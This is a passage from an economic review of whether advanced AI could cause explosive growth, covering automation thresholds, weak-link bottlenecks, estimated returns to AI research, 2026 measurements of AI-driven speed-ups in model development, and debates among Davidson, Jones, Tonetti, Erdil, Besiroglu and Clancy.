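Davidson and colleagues use "explosive" to mean growth that keeps accelerating, which is different from growth above 30 percent a year. An economy could meet their condition and still grow at 4 percent for a long time. A one-time burst could also keep growth above 30 percent for a decade without meeting the condition.

Under the single equation, the timing can vary widely. When b is below zero, the time to infinity is 1 divided by the product of the starting growth rate and the size of b. Software that triples in efficiency every year grows at a continuous rate of 110 percent, so with b at −0.3 it would reach infinity in three years. An economy growing at 3 percent with b at −0.05 would take 667 years. Both are explosive by this definition. Davidson and colleagues warn that close to the threshold the process may take many decades.

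The 13 percent figure refers to tasks that AI does in place of workers, weighted by their value, in every sector including research. Surveys of how many employees use AI, or how many jobs it could affect, measure different things and usually give larger numbers. In the model, AI labour must also keep growing through investment, so a company that buys a fixed amount of software to do 13 percent of its tasks has not started the process.

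### What happens when some tasks stay slow

The basic version of the model has no bottlenecks, because plentiful machine work can always make up for scarce human work, though at a declining rate. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks and the number of human workers stays the same, a thousand times as many AI workers raise output fourfold, and a million times as many raise it sixteenfold. Output never hits a ceiling, even though people still do the other 80 percent of the tasks.

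Bottlenecks would make each additional AI worker add less, because output would come to depend on the tasks that only people can do. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study this weak-links problem for the economy as a whole. In the condition, each f, which is AI's weight in a field, shrinks as AI becomes abundant. Suppose AI starts with a weight of 16 percent in every field, for a total of 1.2. If abundance cuts that weight to 12 percent, the total falls to 0.9 and the acceleration ends.

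Davidson and colleagues add this drag to the model and find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the example, AI would have to regain about one and a half percentage points of weight everywhere just to return to the threshold, and then keep gaining as the old tasks lost value. This answers the objection in principle. The dispute is then about how fast AI can learn the remaining tasks, which the historical values of b don't show.

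### How much the inputs could change the answer

The software estimate is the least certain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, collect estimates of r, the number of times that technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Since r is roughly 1/b, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. An earlier Forethought study adjusted for gains in what AI can do and for limits on experiments, and estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

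That range is wide enough to support almost any conclusion. At 3.6, automating 28 percent of software research would be enough by itself to reach the threshold, while at 0.4, even the six-year scenario would reach only 0.72, well below it.

For hardware, the figure of 0.2 reflects a period of exceptional progress. Davidson and colleagues note in their Forethought paper that experts see chips approaching the limits of the current technology. If b_H were 1, the same as for software, the requirements would become much harder to meet:

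- Automation in every field would have to reach 29 percent, up from 13.
- Automation in software and hardware research together would have to reach 50 percent, up from 17.
- Hardware research alone would need complete automation.
- The six-year scenario would still pass, but with a total of 1.12, it would take longer.

A b_H of 0.2 may also overstate the contribution of AI researchers. It corresponds to an r of 5, which counts all the inputs to hardware research. If thinking work is only 60 percent of those inputs, as Davidson and colleagues assume, r falls to 3, b_H rises to 0.33, and the threshold for automation everywhere rises from 13 to 18 percent. They then raise r to about 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, and lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. These large adjustments are based on judgement, and they matter more than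 the difference between 13 and 18 percent.

### Whether research needs more computing power

AI researchers test most ideas by training experimental models. If the supply of chips stays the same, a laboratory with a million automated researchers may not be able to run many more tests than before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. It also cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model.

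Suppose research effort depends on labour with an exponent of one third and on experiments with an exponent of two thirds. Multiplying labour by 100 without adding computing power then raises research effort only 4.6-fold. Fully automating the labour would contribute about 0.33 to the condition instead of 1, unless chips also became more plentiful. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing, extra labour would add nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

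Computing power could limit progress even if algorithms kept improving. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that many past improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, better algorithms can raise capability to at most 10,000. But this dependence on scale may partly reflect past incentives, since developers expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to look for methods that work well without them.

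The software itself can also contain a bottleneck. Suppose training takes two processes, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminates the computing that process needs, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then slows to the pace of the part that AI cannot improve.

### Forethought's probabilities for three loops

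Davidson and colleagues at Forethought estimate the chance that AI progress would accelerate once AI did all the work of improving AI. By acceleration they mean that each step in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. They consider three feedback loops, which can operate separately or together.

| Loop | What AI improves | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance when combined with the loops above |
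|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and synthetic data | 1.2 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and chipmaking equipment | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, built by AI and robots | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The loops reinforce one another because their r values add together. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be enough by itself would be 83 percent for the first two and 97 percent for all three. The published figures are lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, all three would weaken if extra intelligence did little to help research.

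These percentages are judgements from what Davidson and colleagues call a "rough research note". They give the chip technology loop only a 65 percent chance despite an estimated r of about 4. They also leave out regulation and other deliberate limits, so they expect the true chances to be lower. The percentages do not apply to GDP. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories, but it is also the most likely to fizzle out. The production loop is more likely to accelerate, but it is slowed by the need to build the mines, power stations and chip plants in Binder's calculations. RAND uses estimates of the software loop in its model of national leads, where speed matters more than the size of the eventual gain.

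### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the software loop. They ask whether AI progress would speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- The first is the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so this is about 1.
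- The second is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests.
- The third is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. This is about 6.5.

The second number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a productivity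 gain of more than ninefold.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If each gain leads to a further gain half as large, the total effect is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. Progress is then twice as fast as before but does not keep accelerating.

The 0.56 is a loose estimate. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold productivity gain very likely too high, and a separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a gain of 1.4 times, the product drops to about 0.14. But one of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Combined with the fourfold productivity gain, that raises the product to about 1.2, above the threshold, unless research effort also grew faster than they assume. Their central value for the return to research matches the one in the condition for explosive growth, but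 both calculations use the study by Ho and colleagues, so the match is not independent confirmation.

The average since early 2025 may also understate the loop's current strength, because recent models have probably helped researchers more per index point than early ones did. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a note on the paper (METR 2026), they describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

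### What the laboratories report

AI companies' measures of automated research give very different impressions. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a figure that Anthropic published in September. If f_S were 26 percent, it would add 0.26 to the condition for explosive growth, about a quarter of the threshold. But leading work that still involves people is different from replacing them, and Anthropic is only one company.

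Code output has grown faster than the research it serves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from asking chatbots for short snippets to using agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the code merged per engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The time people need to check the code then became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. That figure measures AI use, and the benefit could be far smaller.

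Tests on a fixed research problem give more modest results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work in the late stages. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve a highly optimized version, and that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

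The newest evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It also gave a range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for wider uncertainty. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI use in research and judged that growth in computing power did not explain it.

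The measured pace of progress is stronger evidence than the staff surveys, which can mislead badly. In informal polls, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but the measured pace had only roughly doubled. METR's interval does not establish a full doubling, and a single year cannot show that the faster pace will last. Even a full doubling would be consistent with a feedback loop well below the threshold. METR found that staff mostly use AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that independent contributions by AI could soon matter more.

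Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. Diario Popular also reports that the speed-up may look too large because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

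A measured speed-up in AI progress cannot by itself show whether improvements have begun to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound over successive development cycles. In that model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. Rising research difficulty can later bring it back down.

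Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might have little effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, in areas such as software and mathematics where computers can check answers quickly. In the condition for explosive growth, f_S would then be high while the other three shares stayed near zero. With b_S at about 1, the total could not exceed the threshold even if AI did all software research.

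## Allowing for tasks that stay slow or cannot be automated

Even if AI did all software research, nurses, electricians and judges would still work at roughly their old pace. Economists call such work a weak link because production requires it and it improves slowly.

The extent to which weak links limit output depends on their share of the economy and on how well people can make do with less of them. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the scarce thing limits output no matter how plentiful everything else becomes. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one thing is enough for unlimited output.

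### What free and unlimited machine work would add

At σ = 0.5, an economy behaves like a journey. If nine hours of a ten-hour trip become instantaneous, the traveller arrives in one hour, ten times as fast as before, and nothing further can be gained on those nine hours. In the same way, if machines do tasks worth a share s of the economy for free and in unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The general formula comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*:

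output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so at σ = 0.5 free and unlimited software would make the country only 2 percent richer. If machines did 90 percent of the economy's work, also free and in unlimited amounts, output would rise tenfold. Over ten years, that is growth of about 26 percent a year, after which this source of growth is used up. The 90 percent figure is an illustrative input to the formula, and no published model forecasts it.

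The formula assumes that everyone stays in the same line of work. If the people and equipment that machines displace all move to the remaining tenth of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times the resources. Output then rises another tenfold, which is how Erdil and Besiroglu get the 100-fold rise described earlier. Growth is then 58 percent a year instead of 26. In this example, how easily an accountant can become an electrician therefore matters as much as the automation itself.

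The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case.

| What machines do for free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

The cognitive row uses Jones and Tonetti's assumption that half of all pay, or a third of GDP, goes to work that a person could do remotely at a computer.

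A common error is to measure automation by the number of tasks that machines do instead of the value of those tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in American private business in 2023, but capital earned only 42 percent of income. People earned the other 58 percent for doing the remaining 19 percent of tasks, because scarce tasks are expensive.

The argument depends on which estimate of σ is used. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a review of many studies, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.7 more realistic for what consumers want. With a tenth of tasks not automated and workers free to move between jobs, output rises 27-fold at 0.3 and more than 2,000-fold at 0.7. Most of the evidence measures how easily machines replace workers in general, which is different from σ. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are an upper limit for σ, because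 firms in those studies could respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

They also point to the share of total income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. A σ below 1 would produce that pattern. This is good evidence about computers that could do a limited range of tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that could take over the scarce tasks too.

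### What automation contributed in the past

In Jones and Tonetti's model, each industry has a fixed list of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches a task to machines when the two costs are equal, so the switch saves nothing on the day it happens. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have. They write this as

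TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. In American private business, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1 percent a year and an improvement gap of at least 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying the 3.6-point gap by capital's share of 0.35 and subtracting 0.1 gives the observed 1.2 percent.

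They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating more tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving. The machines' work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and nearly all spending would have gone to people, whose productivity at their tasks hardly rose. TFP growth would have lost at least 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points, or 87 percent. Better machines raised long-run growth mainly because firms kept using them for more tasks.

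The size of that result is less certain. At σ = 0.1 the loss is at least 57 percent, and at σ = 0.5 it is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's contribution at "around half", possibly on a different measure. The paper's numbers may still change, according to its March version.

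The weakest part of the method is the measure of automation. No statistical agency records which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

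Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see whether the answers agree. They also test a case in which the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate. The gap between how fast machines and people improve then shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, the baseline rises to 1.1 percent, and automation explains almost nothing. The 87 percent figure therefore depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's account of who did what in 1950.

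### Two simulations of the future

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on new ideas, ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The two simulations differ in how fast machines improve:

| | History continues | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
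|---|---|---|
| Machine improvement minus human improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over at the start | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Explosion | Not in the main case | Infinite income around 2060 |

If past trends continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth. Jones and Tonetti vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is 3 percent, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people improve, which they set at 0.5 percent a year. If the share is zero and machines reach the last task, growth explodes. But the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from decades of ordinary growth figures which path the economy was on.

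The slow simulation is also closer to an explosion than its growth rates suggest. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the counterpart of the explosion condition in the previous section, growth explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. Their estimate for the past is 1.7 percent. Growth in the simulation approaches 19 percent a year, but extremely slowly. A measurement that depends on ChatGPT is too imprecise to distinguish 1.7 from 1.75, so the simulation is stronger evidence that growth would accelerate slowly than that the acceleration would stay mild.

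In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones concludes that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth accelerates. His slides for a May 2026 talk with the same title contain newer simulations. The slow path is almost unchanged, but growth in the fast one now reaches 13 percent, compared with the March figure of 9.6 percent.

Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one essential link can stop a whole chain. An AI that excels only at software could help someone attack the financial system while barely affecting GDP. This supports Aschenbrenner's point that a military advantage from hacking could come before any economic one.

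Critics reply that both simulations automate tasks too slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to an earlier version of the paper and found nothing in the model that is particular to AI. He lists several things that could speed growth up:

- Companies would aim their research at the tasks that limit output, whereas in the model new ideas help with every task.
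- AI could improve AI directly.
- Investors could pay for digital workers, which would ease the shortage of human labour.
- AI could make people better at the remaining tasks without replacing them.
- AI could make research itself more productive, changing numbers that the model takes from history.

Coey gives no alternative growth rate and concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them. Bayesian Investor makes the objection more directly in a personal blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because they expect robots to match a typical worker at general physical labour by about 2030. They argue that σ hardly matters once people are no longer the weak links.

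That conclusion follows if the robots arrive. But for the human share of tasks to fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2030, as forecast, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks at about 42 percent a year, ten times the rate in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes the trend will extend to physical work.

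Jones and Tonetti's data cannot rule out a change of pace, because their figures for private business end in 2023 and those for the computer industry end in 2017. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes, but the fast one only applies the past speed of one industry to the whole economy, so it is not an upper limit.

### Why some estimates are so low

Acemoglu reached his low estimate by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. If, for example, AI affects tasks worth 5 percent of the economy over ten years and makes them 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent, which is less than 0.08 points a year. Acemoglu's own result is below 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. His figure for GDP, quoted earlier, is somewhat higher because rising productivity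 also attracts investment.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. By the same multiplication, that would require, for example, a 25 percent saving on tasks worth 28 percent of the economy. They disagree with Acemoglu about how many tasks AI will affect in the next decade and how much money it will save. Company data could eventually settle the disagreement.

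Both estimates leave out most of what could make growth explosive. The multiplication has no term for AI that speeds up research, for AI workers that companies can build in any number, or for tasks that AI learns to do after the ten years end. It also works only for small changes. If machines did 90 percent of the economy's work for free, the multiplication would give a gain of 90 percent, while the weak-links formula at σ = 0.5 would give a tenfold rise. An analyst can therefore accept Acemoglu's figure for the coming decade and still expect explosive growth once AI can do nearly everything.

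### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine reasons why AI that can do most human work might still not produce growth of 30 percent a year. They judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth.

| Objection | Their reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | The gains are too tempting, and AI will become too cheap to train, for restrictions to last worldwide | Unlikely |
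| Land, energy or capital runs short | The economy could use perhaps 100 times as much land and energy | Unlikely |
| Automation takes too long | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | This matters only if people must keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new technology | Very unlikely |
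| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors were small, and agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
| People prefer human service | Output could still rise a thousandfold or more | Very unlikely |
| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Neither could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit production | The economy is nowhere near those limits | Very unlikely |

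Each of the nine objections is rated "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. If those ratings meant 15 percent and 5 percent, and the objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be only 36 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because very capable AI would help to overcome all of them. They therefore put explosive growth at about even odds and consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low.

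Governments could limit the largest training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or restrict the data that developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to keep its industrial technology at home. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers often got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

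The British case is good evidence that a country struggles to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but weaker evidence about rules on using a technology at home. A law that requires a licensed doctor to sign every prescription needs no worldwide enforcement, and an economy can have thousands of such laws. In the weak-links formula, each one adds a little to the share of tasks that people still do.

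**Land, energy and materials.** Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover only 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use grew in step with output, growth of 30 percent a year would fill the rest in about 16 years. These limits allow many years of explosive growth, but not permanent growth. These figures don't show how quickly anyone could build the power stations, which limited growth in Binder's calculations.

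On capital, Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10 percent and briefly reached 15, so the world would need only to double China's best rate. They also look at history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farmers, and only one new obstacle has appeared in that time, the limit on how fast populations can grow. From that single case they roughly estimate a 40 percent chance that another obstacle will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold, then lower the figure because the specific candidates look weak.

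In Asterisk, Besiroglu argues that anyone who claims a raw material will stop growth must show that the economy needs it, that it has no possible substitute, and that even a great effort would fail to raise its supply roughly tenfold. A tenfold increase would support growth of 30 percent a year for less than nine years if the material were never used more efficiently. This is a fair burden of proof, but it is easier to meet than he suggests.

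Erdil and Besiroglu's best reply is that steady automation produces accelerating growth. Suppose σ is 0.5, people move freely to the remaining tasks, and machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks every year. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year, by 4 percent when half the tasks are left, and by 23 percent when a tenth are left. Growth passes 30 percent only after 92 years, when people have 8 percent of the tasks left. Slow growth for most of a century can therefore precede explosive growth, provided that machines can do the last tasks.

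**Demand for human service.** Some people may always want a human therapist, teacher or musician, just as audiences watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think this applies to 5 or 10 percent of present tasks. With σ at about 0.7, that would still allow output to rise more than a thousandfold. If people kept 25 percent of tasks and σ were one third, they calculate that output could still rise eightfold. They describe this as roughly tenfold, and as enough for explosive growth if it took less than a decade. At 30 percent a year, an eightfold rise takes just under eight years.

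But when they discuss unreliable AI, they use the same two numbers to conclude that explosive growth would quite plausibly fail to occur. The reason people keep the tasks doesn't change the arithmetic. Neither conclusion follows without a time frame, because an eightfold rise would count as explosive over six years but not over twenty.

They add that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if consumers' tastes held back GDP growth. Those quantities may matter more than GDP for judging a national lead.

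In his *Asterisk* debate with Besiroglu, Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, discussed slow physical experiments, which are not among the nine objections. He argued that crops need time to grow, diseases need time to develop, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can see whether it explodes. A robot learning a trade might have to learn at the pace of a human apprentice, because the data it learns from comes from doing the work.

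Besiroglu replied that laboratories could launch a hundred different rockets at once instead of one a year, design each test to reveal more, and replace some tests with simulations. That would help most where the experiments are independent. Extra laboratories save much less time when each result determines what to try next, as often happens in drug development. If 20 percent of a project's time is spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, the project can go at most five times faster.

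### Clancy's 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu's 65 percent

In their spring 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agreed to call growth explosive if it reached at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century for at least ten years. Clancy applied this to American income per person, which grew by about 2 percent a year, so his threshold was 20 percent a year. Both assumed AI that could do the vast majority of human tasks. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

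Their threshold is lower than Davidson's 30 percent. Clancy placed most of his probability near the low end, so his probability of 30 percent growth would be even lower. Besiroglu's 65 percent and the even odds in his paper with Erdil come largely from the same arguments, so an analyst should not count them as independent forecasts.

Clancy explained his doubts with a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventors must complete many tasks to invent a new technology and cannot skip any. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, which frees 1 percent of the workers to help with the rest. But research also gets harder, so every task needs 1 percent more work each year. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task.

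He thought neither was likely, because of what he called "a billion little bottlenecks". No single bottleneck would be enough, but physical work, missing data, licences, planning permission and slow experiments would each delay AI somewhere. Industries without such obstacles might progress explosively, but their products would become cheap and make up little of GDP. Some of the extra intelligence would also be wasted on zero-sum contests, such as advertising and patent lawsuits.

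Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth probably requires faster or complete automation. He argued that earlier machines each did a narrow job and forced companies to reorganize around them, while one AI system could take over many tasks at once with few other changes. Investors could also buy more computing power much faster than a country could train engineers. By the end, he accepted that any probability between 25 and 75 percent was reasonable.

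Clancy's strongest evidence is that a century of automation left growth unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu weaken this evidence by pointing out that, when automation is slow, growth can stay low until very few tasks are left to automate. Besiroglu has no historical evidence as strong, because no technology has yet been able to do most human work.

### The share of tasks left to people

Both sides accept that faster or complete automation is the main route to explosive growth, so the key quantities are the share of tasks left to people and how fast it falls. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when capital's share of income is stable, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth rate, where x is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. The table converts the results to growth over a full year.

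| Rate at which machines take over remaining tasks | Human share halves every | Growth from automation at σ = 0.3 | Growth from automation at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (private business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 4% a year (computer industry) | 17 years | 6% | 8% |
| 13% a year | 5 years | 20% | 30% |
| 18% a year | 4 years | 29% | 43% |

Growth of 30 percent a year therefore requires the share of tasks left to humans to halve every four or five years. Besiroglu predicted in 2023 that computing power would go from enough to automate 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent within a few decades. If automation kept pace with computing power, the human share would fall from 80 to 10 percent. At σ = 0.5, a fall over 20 years gives growth of 23 percent a year, which passes his own threshold, but a fall over 30 years gives only 15 percent. At σ = 0.7, the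 fall over 30 years gives 26 percent.

Cutting the share of tasks not yet automated from 10 percent to 5 matters as much as cutting it from 80 to 40, because the effect depends on the proportional fall. Jones and Tonetti's exercise with ChatGPT is currently the closest thing to a measure of this fall. Other researchers could repeat it every year with the same list of tasks and check the results against industry records.

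The link between the human share and growth is weaker in some other models. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies an economy in which data from automated tasks helps machines learn new ones. If machines eventually take over every task, the human share falls only slowly in the long run, yet growth can still be explosive once capital accumulates. A slow decline in the human share would be strong evidence against explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's model but would not rule it out in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's.

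The human share could also fall quickly but stop early. If it fell from its 2023 level of 19 percent to 5 percent and stayed there, output would rise about sevenfold at σ = 0.3 and about fourteenfold at σ = 0.5. Over ten years, that would be growth of 21 or 31 percent a year. Growth would then return to the pace at which people improve at the tasks they still do.

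## Checking the estimate against past growth, current data and forecasts

Results from the models in the last three sections range from a fraction of a percentage point of extra growth to infinite output, mainly because the modelers chose different inputs. Past growth, current statistics and published forecasts depend less on such choices. But they all come from a world in which machines cannot do most human work, so they are limited evidence about growth in a world where machines can.

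### Ten thousand years of growth

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. If the richest countries keep that pace until 2100, world output will grow slightly faster, because population will grow and poorer countries will catch up. Davidson contrasts this steady record with longer-run data used by his colleague David Roodman, in which growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Growth has therefore risen tenfold twice, and Davidson argues that another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, deserves serious consideration.

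Roodman fitted a power law to the data back to 10,000 BCE. On such a curve, the growth rate doubles whenever the time left before a fixed end date halves, and output becomes infinite on that date. For Roodman's curve, the date is 2047. Davidson notes that many other simple curves fitted to the same data also pass 30 percent growth within a few decades.

Such curves fit the recent past badly. If growth was 0.3 percent in 1400, 647 years before 2047, a curve with that end date gives about 9 percent in 2026, with 21 years left, but the world economy grows by about 3 percent. A cruder extrapolation is even less accurate. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been shorter in the same proportion, it would have taken 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s.

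Davidson attributes the break to a change in population growth. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which ended this feedback. AI that could replace people in production and research would restore it, because higher output could pay for more machines. If this explanation is right, the long record supports explosive growth only if AI can replace people in this way. The same theory makes stagnation plausible without AI, because slower population growth eventually means fewer new researchers.

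He also argues, without relying on a theory of growth, that if nobody fully understands why growth rose before, 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another rise. He gives the recent record more weight for the near future and the long record more weight for later decades.

Davidson's summary gives no probability for explosive growth by 2100. The closest estimates are Cotra's, which are about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100 for AI that brings growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. Davidson concluded that economics provides no good reason to dismiss such estimates, which is a weaker claim than endorsing them.

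### Whether a tenfold rise is a meaningful precedent

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's work at Open Philanthropy's request. His *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* called 30 percent growth very unlikely. He objects that a ratio of growth rates depends almost entirely on the starting rate. A rise from 0.3 to 3 percent is tenfold, and another tenfold rise would bring growth to 30 percent. But a rise from 0.03 to 3 percent is a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. If growth started at zero, the ratio would be infinite. In percentage points, the rise is about 3 from any of these starting rates. Going from 3 to 30 percent would be a rise of 27 points, and history contains no rise close to that size.

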